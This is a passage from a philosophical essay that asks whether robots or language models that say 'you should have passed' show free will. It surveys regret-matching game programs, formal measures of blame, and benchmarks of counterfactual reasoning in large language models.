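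Farnsworth's condition may still identify something important about living things. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018), he writes that so far only organisms combine this closure with a goal of their own, though he doesn't rule out artificial ones. A simulated cell wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't assemble the hardware it runs on. Robots that mined their own metal and built their own successors might qualify. But if those robots used the same software to decide when to pass, it would be odd if mining metal and building successors made their decisions free.

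### Computers that don't exist as wholes

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) reach a more radical conclusion in *Only what exists can cause*, using integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious if it has causal power over itself as a single whole. To measure this, researchers would divide the system where doing so reduces that power least, and calculate how much is lost. If none is lost, the system is only a collection of smaller things. When systems overlap, as a brain region and its neurons do, the theory holds that only the one that would lose the most power exists in its own right.

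Tononi and colleagues conclude that people have genuine free will. When a woman considers two options, weighs her reasons and raises her hand, her conscious decision is what exists and acts, and her neurons don't exist alongside it as rival causes. If a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises her hand while she is in dreamless sleep, no conscious decision is responsible. Unlike van Inwagen, they don't see determinism as a threat to free will. They hold that freedom requires options in the mind at the moment of choice, not several possible futures, and that someone with strong reasons should freely make the same choice again and again.

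A computer does much worse. The paper describes a circuit of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two behave identically, but the four gates form a small whole, while the computer can be divided into parts without losing anything. Some of those parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have causal power as wholes, but that power would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues think this holds for conventional computers of any size, although they leave aside quantum computers and those built to resemble brains. A computer that precisely simulated a person's neurons could predict each of her choices without making any of its own. If it printed "you should have passed", the sentence would come from many tiny components rather than from a speaker.

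The parity reply fails against this view because the difference lies in how the mechanisms are connected. Engineers could in principle calculate that difference from a wiring diagram, so the condition is detectable, though never through conversation. The weak point is the step from consciousness to causation. Even if the theory correctly identifies which systems are conscious, it doesn't obviously follow that only those systems can properly cause anything. On this view, a rock that rolls downhill and crushes an empty car doesn't properly cause the crash either, though Tononi and colleagues see no need to stop saying that it does. This everyday sense of "cause" is enough for Pearl's counterfactuals and for List's test of whether changing a robot's intention would change what it does.

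## Is the sign too weak? Programs that calculate regret and blame

Long before Pearl proposed his sign, computers were working out what would have happened if they had acted differently. Some short programs learn to play games this way, and researchers have written formulas for how much blame an agent deserves. Almost nobody thinks these programs have free will. If they already do what Pearl's robots would do, his sign is too weak.

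### One round of rock, paper, scissors

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced a learning method called regret matching. After each round, the program calculates a regret for every action it could have taken. This regret is just a number, equal to what that action would have earned minus what the program actually earned, with the other players' choices held fixed. The program then picks its next action at random, in proportion to its positive regrets so far.

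*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser of each round pays the winner a dollar. The program plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. In the next round, it therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds the new regrets to the old ones.

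| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

These are real counterfactuals. The program carries out two of Pearl's three steps when it replaces rock with scissors, keeps the opponent's paper the same and recomputes the result. It doesn't need the other step, inferring hidden facts, because it can see the opponent's move.

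An opponent who knew the rule could exploit the program's bias in each round. Neller and Lanctot therefore recommend letting copies of the program play each other many times and using their average behaviour. In this game, the average approaches playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. Their printed version trains against an opponent that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 dollars a round on average, and the program finds this strategy with fewer than a hundred lines of code.

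### Poker hands and teammates

A complete plan for playing poker has to cover every combination of cards and bets. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains that plain regret matching would have to store a regret for each complete plan, and there are far too many. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) with counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores separate regrets for each decision point. A decision point is everything the player can see at the time, which is her own cards and the bets so far.

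At each decision point, the program compares its current strategy with always folding, always calling or always raising there. It weights each difference by how likely the game was to reach that point if the player had tried to get there, which depends on the cards and the opponent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole strategy can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point. The program can therefore improve its whole strategy by reducing the regret at each point separately.

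The program also averages over the cards it can't see. Suppose that calling a bet would lose 2 chips against a strong hand and win 4 against a weak one, and that the betting so far makes a strong hand three times as likely as a weak one. Calling is then worth 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5 chips, so the program calculates no regret for folding, even if the opponent was bluffing. Its regret is therefore closer to fair criticism than the hindsight in the goalkeeper example was.

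Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to a two-player form of Texas hold'em. They grouped similar hands, which cut the game from almost 10<sup>18</sup> states to about 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. They ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors, dealing random hands so that the averaging over hidden cards happened across many rounds. Within the simplified game, even the strongest possible opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

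Members of a team have a different problem. If they share a single score, none of them can tell how much it contributed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, handle this kind of credit assignment with a method called COMA. During training, a separate program called the critic estimates how well the team can expect to do if its members take particular actions. For each member, COMA then computes

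A = Q(actual actions) − Σ π(u′) × Q(actual actions, with u′ in place of this member's)

Q is the critic's estimate, u′ stands for each action open to the member, and π(u′) is the probability that the member currently chooses it. The teammates' actions stay fixed. If A is negative, the member did worse than it usually would in that situation, and training makes the action less likely.

Suppose that when defenders are close, a soccer robot shoots 75% of the time and passes 25% of the time. The critic estimates a 20% chance of a goal from a shot and 60% from a pass, so the robot's average chance is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the robot shoots, the shot gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. A pass would have got 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, which in effect means the robot should have passed.

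The critic estimates what a pass would earn on average in that situation. Unlike Pearl's first step, it doesn't use the result of the play to infer what a pass would have earned on that occasion. As the goalkeeper example showed, the program learns just as well without that inference.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate program controlling each unit. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles in four scenarios. A version with the same kind of critic, but a general estimate of the situation instead of the counterfactual average, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. Programs were therefore already using counterfactual criticism to improve teamwork a year before Pearl told Quanta Magazine about his soccer robots. Researchers still use these methods. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*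 (2025) builds on regret matching, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) builds on counterfactual credit assignment.

McCarthy, who credited chess programs with a minimal kind of free will, might have said the same of these programs. He thought free will comes in degrees, so he could accept that the sign is easy to produce and conclude that a little free will is common. Pearl can't easily give the same answer, because he was predicting something robots had not yet done. He must have had more in mind than a calculation that poker programs had been making since 2007.

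### Degrees of responsibility

Blame involves more than working out which action to change, but some researchers have written formulas for responsibility and blame using the kind of causal model that Pearl developed.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. Under that definition, a vote can be a cause of an 11–0 victory even though changing it alone would not have changed the result, because it would have been decisive if enough other votes had been different. The paper defines the vote's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make it decisive. In a 6–5 victory, k is 0, so each winning vote has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other voters would have to switch, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

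Their degree of blame also depends on what an agent knew. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Before firing, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The measure of responsibility also matches people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game, and Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, and they acknowledge that moral questions seem to require both.

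### A formula for blameworthiness

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also consider what other actions were available and what the person would have had to sacrifice to take them. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but people wouldn't normally blame him for it.

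Their calculation first finds how much more likely an action made the outcome than an alternative would have:

δ = max(0, Pr([A = a]φ) − Pr([A = a′]φ))

It then reduces this number if the alternative would have cost more:

db<sub>N</sub>(a, a′, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

- A is the variable for the agent's action, a is what the agent did, and a′ is an alternative.
- φ is the bad outcome.
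- Pr([A = a]φ) is the probability, before anyone acts, that doing a results in φ.
- c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, such as effort or danger.
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less the cost excuses.
- db<sub>N</sub>(a, a′, φ) is the degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′.

The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness, db<sub>N</sub>(a, φ), is the highest value that any alternative gives.

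Suppose a soccer robot takes a shot that uses no battery and has a 0.9 chance of failing to score. It could have passed, using 2 units of battery with a 0.5 chance of failure, or dribbled around the defenders, using 8 units with a 0.3 chance of failure.

| Alternative | δ | Blameworthiness if N = 10 | Blameworthiness if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 98/100 = 0.392 |
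| Dribble | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 2/10 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 92/100 = 0.552 |

If N is 10, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.32, and the appropriate complaint is "you should have passed". If N is 100, it is 0.552, and the complaint becomes "you should have dribbled". The two alternatives tie when N is 20. A spreadsheet with a row for each alternative could calculate these values, and a second formula could print the complaint.

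The spreadsheet could not choose N, however. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that to the person who builds the model, who also decides what counts as a cost and whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but we shouldn't judge him by his own estimate. We should judge a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug warning by what he would have known if he had read it.

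The formula also depends on an assumption of free will. In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the problem of determinism and assume that agents always have choices. Someone could therefore enter a thermostat's two settings into a spreadsheet and calculate a degree of blameworthiness for a cold room. The result would not be evidence that the thermostat or the spreadsheet was free.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might use the word "responsibility" for what they call blameworthiness. On their definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is fully blameworthy for the one death. They handle intention separately, by asking whether the agent would still have preferred its action if the action had made no difference to the outcome in question. Suppose a robot that gets points for personal glory as well as for team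 goals shoots instead of passing. If it would have passed had the glory been guaranteed either way, it shot for the glory. A program with information about the robot's goals could calculate this too, and so identify the selfish shooter whom Strawson would resent.

### Adding a model of itself

A defender of Pearl's sign might reply that these programs have no model of themselves, which Pearl thought a machine would need. In a loose sense, even regret matching has one, because the program stores a list of its options and its probability of taking each. COMA also judges a member's actions using that member's own probabilities. But neither program represents why it acts as it does.

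A programmer could add that quite easily. A robot might have two rules, "shoot when the goal is near" and "pass when defenders are close", each with a priority. When both apply, it follows the one with the higher priority. It records which rule it followed, what it was about to do and how the play turned out. After a failure, it lowers the priority of the rule responsible. If someone asks why it shot, it prints "The goal was near", which is true. It could also report that it had been able to pass. McCarthy thought that "rather simple computer systems" could represent the thought "I can, but I won't" and act on it.

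This toy robot has a small causal model of its own software and a memory of its intentions, so it meets Pearl's description. The self-model makes the sign somewhat stronger, because the robot's complaints about itself refer to a real part of its program. If a robot only repeated "I should have passed", the words wouldn't refer to anything in its program. But this self-model represents only two rules, and it is no better evidence of free will than the rules themselves.

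Perhaps only a detailed self-model counts as evidence. Detail is useful when a machine has many interacting habits and must find the one a criticism applies to. The evidence then comes from how well the machine handles criticisms its programmers didn't foresee, and the self-model helps explain that performance.

### Going beyond a fixed game

These programs also apply a fixed rule to a fixed game. The fixed rule gives a compatibilist no good reason to dismiss them, because people follow fixed rules too if determinism is true.

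The fixed game is a more serious limitation, although regret matching requires little information about the game. Hart and Mas-Colell's second paper, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describes a version for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received, not the rules or even how many opponents they have. If everyone uses this method, their play still settles into the same kind of equilibrium. A short program can therefore learn many different games.

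But a program has to learn each game from the beginning, so what it learns about rock-paper-scissors doesn't help it play poker. Even within poker, Zinkevich and colleagues' program keeps separate regrets for about 57 million decision points. What it learns about one hand applies to a similar hand only because the researchers decided in advance which hands to treat alike. COMA's neural networks can generalise across situations, but each unit still chooses from a list of actions that someone else wrote.

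Pearl's house robot has to do more. It has to infer that its owner's complaint about the vacuuming also applies to the blender, and that it could sweep instead. A programmer could write a short program with rules about noise and sleep in one house. But the programmer, not the robot, would have worked out what the complaint covers, and would have to do so again when the owner complained about the smell of bleach.

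A fair comparison, though, has to include everything a system has stored, not just its lines of code. A short learning procedure can produce a very large trained system, as it does with language models, and what that system can do depends on what it has learned.

This addition matters on List's view of free will. An engineer can explain the poker program's next move completely from its table of regrets. If a robot extended its owner's complaint to appliances and places that nobody had prepared it for, the engineer would probably have to explain this by mentioning what the robot was trying to achieve and what it took its options to be. That would be a reason to see the robot as choosing, though List would also ask whether its intentions controlled its actions.

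### Addressing someone

Pearl's robots talk to each other, whereas a regret-matching program only adjusts its own play. With one more line of code, the program could send its opponent the message "You should have played paper" whenever paper would have done better. The opponent could be a copy of the program that adds the message to its regrets.

Messages are most useful when they give the hearer new information. Foerster and colleagues gave their critic information about the whole battlefield, while each unit had information only about what was within its firing range. The critic's feedback could therefore reveal more about a unit's mistakes than the unit's own information could. But a smoke alarm can also detect a fire before the people asleep upstairs notice it, and nobody takes this as a sign that the alarm has free will.

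A considerate speaker also takes account of what the hearer knew. The winger might complain only if the shooter could have seen that the winger was unmarked. This is harder than sending every complaint to everyone, but the formula for blameworthiness already allows for it. The winger would enter the probabilities that were reasonable from the shooter's position and stay silent if the result was close to zero.

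Darwall would add that a demand needs a hearer that can hold itself to what is demanded. The hearer would have to be able to do more with the criticism than obey or ignore it. Sending even a well-chosen message doesn't meet that condition.

### Accepting or disputing a criticism

A regret-matching program can't dispute the regrets it calculates. A player who hears "you should have passed" can agree or answer that the winger was offside. This ability makes the sign much stronger, because the player treats the criticism as something that could be wrong.

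A short program can handle some disputes, since accepting an excuse may only require changing two numbers. Suppose the robot winger assumes that the shooter saw the goalkeeper start forward. With the goalkeeper coming forward, a shot fails nine times in ten and a pass one time in ten. If the two actions are otherwise equally good, the shooter's blameworthiness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The shooter then reports that a defender was blocking its camera. Given what it could see, a shot and a pass were equally likely to fail, so the winger changes both probabilities to 0.5, gets a blameworthiness of 0 and withdraws the complaint.

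But the winger could also answer that the shooter should have moved its head, just as the doctor should have read the warning. The robots then disagree about which probabilities to use, and the formula doesn't determine which are right. They might also disagree about whether saving battery power is a good excuse, or whether the winger has left out an alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect such disagreements, and say people will be far from complete agreement about what a reasonable person would think.

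A programmer could give the robots a rule for settling each of these disputes, for example that looking around is always worth two units of battery. Then someone could ask whether that rule is fair, and the robots would need another one. A machine that could argue at any of these points would be doing what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave to the person who builds the model. It would have to give up its position for good objections but not for bad ones, including objections its programmers had never thought of. A short program with stock replies might get through a few exchanges, but it would soon accept a silly complaint or reject a sound one.

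A short program can therefore have a simple self-model, send well-aimed complaints and accept factual excuses. Being able to apply a criticism to unforeseen cases and argue about the standards behind it matters more. Both abilities give a compatibilist some reason to think that a robot responds to reasons, although neither would satisfy incompatibilists, or Véliz, who requires feeling. An experimenter could test for both by putting the robot on an unfamiliar team whose rules reward passes differently. When a new teammate told it "you should have passed", the robot would have to change its play in the right situations or give a good reason not to.

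## Do language models understand the counterfactuals they state, or copy them?

Language models readily argue about the standards behind a criticism, which short programs can't do. If someone describes a missed pass to a chatbot, it can explain why the player should have passed and respond to the excuse that a defender was in the way by withdrawing or defending the criticism. This appears to satisfy Pearl's sign, but the model may be copying, because it learns by predicting what people write, and people have written such sentences for thousands of years.

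Mackenzie recalls in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) that in 2018 Pearl thought machine learning had not moved past the first rung of his "ladder of causation", which ranks causal questions by how much a learner must know to answer them. *CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates the three rungs with students who drink coffee. The first rung, seeing, covers whether coffee drinkers get higher test scores. The second, doing, covers whether scores would improve if someone made students drink coffee. The third, imagining, covers whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, would have scored lower without it. Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation can take a learner from the first rung to the second.

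### Copying other people's causal models

On the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2024, Pearl explained how language models get around this limit. They train on articles by people who already had causal models of the world. A language model can copy those causal models without learning anything from the world itself. It then mixes the copies into what Pearl called a "salad of rumors", though he admitted he didn't know how the salad works.

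*Causal Parrots* (2023) makes a similar objection more formally. It conjectures that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. For example, many people have written that pushing down a barometer's needle won't bring rain, so a program could learn this answer from which words occur together, without representing air pressure.

The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme imitator in 1981. His imaginary machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and answers by looking up the right one. Nobody could build it, because the table would be far too large. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a more realistic comparison, describing a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, "you should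 have passed" is a line that suits the character of a disappointed teammate, and the model that produces it need not be disappointed.

Role play explains a model's reproachful tone better than its reasoning. An actor can play an angry chess champion without being angry, but he has to find good moves to beat a strong opponent in an unscripted game. Likewise, a model could play a disappointed teammate without being disappointed, but to say correctly which pass would have scored in a game nobody has described before, it has to work out the answer somehow.

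### Can Pearl still say that faking it is having it?

In the AI Podcast interview where Pearl said "faking it is having it", he also said that "you can only fake if you have it". He reasoned that a rule book of ready-made answers would be impossibly large even for a toy story, so a machine that answers well must use the structure of the problem. This is a good reason to doubt that we will ever meet Block's machine. But Pearl assumed that a machine must either store every answer or understand the problem. A machine can also borrow answers to familiar questions from human writing and do badly on the rest, and an examiner who asks only familiar questions won't notice.

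But someone can understand a causal model they borrowed from others. A doctor gets most of what she knows about the causes of disease from books and teachers, and she understands it if she can apply it to a patient unlike any in the books. So Pearl's remark about where language models get their causal models doesn't show that language models lack them.

Pearl's slogan therefore still holds for counterfactual reasoning if the questions are unfamiliar, but not for the words of blame, which any system trained on human text can easily copy. His soccer robots were a better test in this respect, at least if they had learned only from playing soccer.

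Pearl prefers to test language models with a story about a firing squad. A captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl then asks what would have happened if the first rifleman had refrained. The prisoner would still be dead, because the captain's signal would still have made the second rifleman shoot. The first model Pearl tried told him that firing squads were illegal in California. It gave the right answer only after he had repeated assumptions that the story already implied, and he called the exchange "an exercise in prompting". A questioner who knows the answer and keeps prompting until he gets it can't tell how much of it came from the model.

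### Benchmarks of counterfactual reasoning

Researchers reduce this problem by giving every model the same questions in the same words. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a program that writes yes-or-no questions for all three rungs of Pearl's ladder and computes the answers from causal models. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, where guessing would score about 50%. Also in 2023, "Reasoning or Reciting?" by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks and found, for example, that GPT-4 was much worse at adding in base 9 than in ordinary base 10. Both results suggested that the models of 2023 relied heavily on familiar material.

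Newer models do much better on CLadder, but it is not clear why. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to write 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason before answering. It did about as well (95.2%) on older CLadder questions whose causal claims contradict common sense, so it was not just reciting familiar facts.

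Clarke and colleagues suspect that the model had learned patterns in how a program generates the questions. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as a question's length and whether its first number is larger than its second, and it answered 87% of the questions correctly. When they deleted the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

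The last result is less damaging than it looks. In some CLadder stories, two things both affect a third but not each other, so changing one never changes the other, whatever the probabilities are. A system that understood the story would answer those questions correctly without any numbers. The overall averages also conceal a large difference between types of question:

| Percentage correct | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
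|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

The second row covers the quantity that Pearl and Mackenzie use for "What if I change my mind?" The random forest beats GPT-5.5 on it, so a high score there is no evidence of causal reasoning. The third row covers questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, which are the closest to "you should have passed". The random forest does no better than chance on these, so the superficial features it used can't explain GPT-5.5's 94%. GPT-5.5 might have found a subtler shortcut, but it gained 24 points from reasoning first, as one would expect if it was working the answers out.

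Other results show that small changes in wording can change the answers. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one question about an overall probability a hundred times, and it was always right. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was almost always wrong. It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. *Vernier* (2026) found that the wording of CLadder questions affected two Qwen models more on the upper two rungs than on the first, although it tested only 68 counterfactual questions.

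### Invented words and hidden numbers

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 counterfactual questions for *CounterBench* about invented things such as "Kelp" and "Ziklo", because nobody can have written about the causes of things that don't exist. A simple question describes a chain in which one thing causes the next, and asks whether the last would occur if the first did not. Half of the answers are yes and half are no. Most of the models they tested scored about 50%, which is about what guessing would score.

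Clarke and colleagues gave these questions to newer models and asked for one-word answers. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning, while the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. They conclude that the models' success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems.

That conclusion may be too strong, because much weaker models have done well on CounterBench. GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% to 75.8% when Chen and colleagues had it write out the causal graph and reason formally. Their own method, which guides a model through Pearl's three steps and then has it check its work, reached 89.9%. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse than these older models at following a chain of causes. A score of 50% can come from giving the same answer every time, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five types of question. A model might do this if it interpreted the questions differently from the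 people who wrote them. In ordinary English, "Kelp causes Ziklo" leaves open whether something else could also cause Ziklo.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using computer code. Suppose a program prints the sum of its input and a hidden number, and it printed −1 when the input was 1. What would it have printed if the input had been 3? The hidden number must be −2, so the answer is 1. Working this out takes all three of Pearl's steps. A model that doesn't first infer the hidden number can get the answer only by luck, and anyone can check the answer by running the code.

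### Open questions and comparisons with people

Most reproaches concern situations that nobody has modelled as a graph or a program. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widely used. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Among GPT-5.5's weaker answers, 49% skipped a step between a cause and its supposed effect, and 15% strayed from the imagined situation. Among GLM-5.1's weaker answers, 39% strayed from it, for instance by reverting to the actual world.

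These scores are hard to interpret because there is no human score to compare them with, and many people would leave out steps too. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers, although its marks agreed fairly well with those of human judges. Half of the score depends on whether an answer clearly states the links between its claims, and a clearly stated link can still be false.

Models can also go wrong by not giving a definite answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, whereas the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. GPT-5.2 tended to answer that the claim held only under certain conditions, which it did 92% of the time on ambiguous cases. That answer is sometimes right, because some of the stories in *CausalT5k* (2026) don't contain enough information to decide.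 But a teammate that answered "it depends" after every missed pass would not be useful, even if it was rarely wrong.

If models only copied people, they should also copy people's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested this with stories in which two causes share an effect. For example, a shot may miss because the keeper saved it or because the player slipped. Someone who knows the shot missed and then learns that the player slipped should think a save less likely, since the slip already explains the miss. People and four language models rated such likelihoods, and the models ranged from reasoning much as people do to following probability theory more closely. A model that reasons better than most people isn't simply averaging what people say, though it could still have learned the correct method from textbooks, as students do.

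*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models struggle with counterfactuals because they train only on what actually happened. Training data does lack counterfactual outcomes, since nobody can record the goal that would have followed a pass nobody made. But it includes many people's opinions about what would have happened. A model can learn to reason about counterfactuals from these opinions, though it can also learn people's prejudices.

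Together, the results make it unlikely that recent models are only copying. GPT-5.5 answers formal counterfactual questions that contradict common sense, and does far better when it can reason first. But some high scores reflect patterns in the test, and the evidence is weaker for open-ended questions, where an invented history can sound plausible without being coherent.

### What success at many tasks proves

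Two theorems bear on this question by showing what a system must have learned in order to succeed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on the patients, so she will make good decisions only if she knows how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

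The proof works by asking the agent what it would do under many mixtures of changes and recording where its decision switches. Those switching points are enough to work out what causes what, and how strongly. The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and that its decisions don't affect those variables. The second assumption fits diagnosis better than soccer, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop it.

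The theorem also reaches only the second rung of Pearl's ladder. An example from Pearl shows why this matters for "you should have". In a trial, a drug makes no difference to how many patients die. It may do nothing to anyone, or it may kill 10% of patients and save another 10%. A doctor who knew only the drug's overall effects could not tell which. If a patient took it and died, "you shouldn't have taken it" would be baseless in the first case but might be correct in the second. An agent could therefore choose well in changing conditions and still be unable to say what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently.

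Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in the same surroundings. Suppose that engineers want to find out what a robot has learned about its chance of scoring from a certain spot. They let it choose between two goals:

- raise its left arm, then score at most *k* times in 100 shots;
- raise its right arm, then score more than *k* times in 100 shots.

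A competent robot raises the arm that goes with the likelier goal. If *k* is 10, it raises its right arm, and if *k* is 60, its left. If it switches when *k* is about 30, its choices contain the information that a shot scores about 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true chance of scoring, and n is the number of steps in the goal. Raising an arm is one step, and each shot adds two (taking it and getting the required result), so n is 201 for 100 shots. δ is how far the robot may fall short of the best possible agent. If P is 0.3 and the robot always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, δ is 0.1 and the error is at most about 0.05. Longer goals make the maximum error smaller, because an agent must know its chances more precisely to plan for them.

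This theorem assumes a finite environment with stable rules, in which the agent can observe everything and get from any state to any other. It does not cover agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

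The theorems do not depend on how an agent works, so they could apply to a language model that acts as an agent. But the model would have to succeed at enough of the right goals, and fluent conversation doesn't show that it can. If it succeeded throughout a small game, it would have a model of that game, not of everything people write about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether language models have world models more generally, and cites Yann LeCun's view that models that generate text one piece at a time lack them in principle. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes a middle position, describing today's language-model agents as having fragments of a world model spread across their prompts, weights, tools and controlling code.

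The theorems also do not fully answer Block. Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Engineers could extract the same probabilities from Block's table if it listed a good action for every goal and situation.

Examining a network's internals can provide more evidence. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The model was therefore using the representation, which it would not need if it were only repeating familiar games. Researchers could run a similar test on a model that produces complaints about missed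 passes, by altering its representation of where the keeper stood and checking whether it still produced the complaint.

### Tests of moral understanding

Even if a model understands the counterfactual in "you should have passed", it may only be imitating the blame. In a moral Turing test, an examiner discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the examiner can't tell which is which. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that this test is the wrong standard because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the examiner or by reasoning badly in a human way. They would rather designers build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and verify.

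This objection matters more for language models, because the human text they learn from contains plenty of unfair blame. A model that excused a star player's selfish shot but blamed a newcomer for the same shot might seem more human than one that judged both players alike, though its blame would be less fair.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers at Google DeepMind similarly distinguished moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). To test competence, examiners need cases in which the familiar answer is wrong, such as a game in which every pass to an unmarked teammate gives the other side a goal. A model that tells a player who kept the ball "you should have passed" is following the usual pattern. A competent model would blame a player who did pass, but only if that player knew the rule. Examiners could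 then change irrelevant details, such as the players' names, to check that the verdict stays the same.

Such tests can show that a model applies standards of blame sensibly, which is much of what a compatibilist wants to know, but not that it cares about those standards. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a related difficulty in research on feelings, which they call the gaming problem. If an animal nurses a wound or gives up food to avoid pain, scientists can treat this as evidence of feeling, because the animal hasn't learned what scientists find convincing. But a language model has learned from text that describes such evidence. It has also learned from many descriptions of people who resent a slight, demand an apology and then forgive, so when it produces the same sequence, that is only weak evidence that anything similar is happening inside it.

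### Agents that have never met human blame

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness that avoids this problem. They would keep an AI system from learning what people say about consciousness, so that it couldn't copy them, and then see whether it came up with ideas that seem to depend on having experiences, such as a mind leaving its body.

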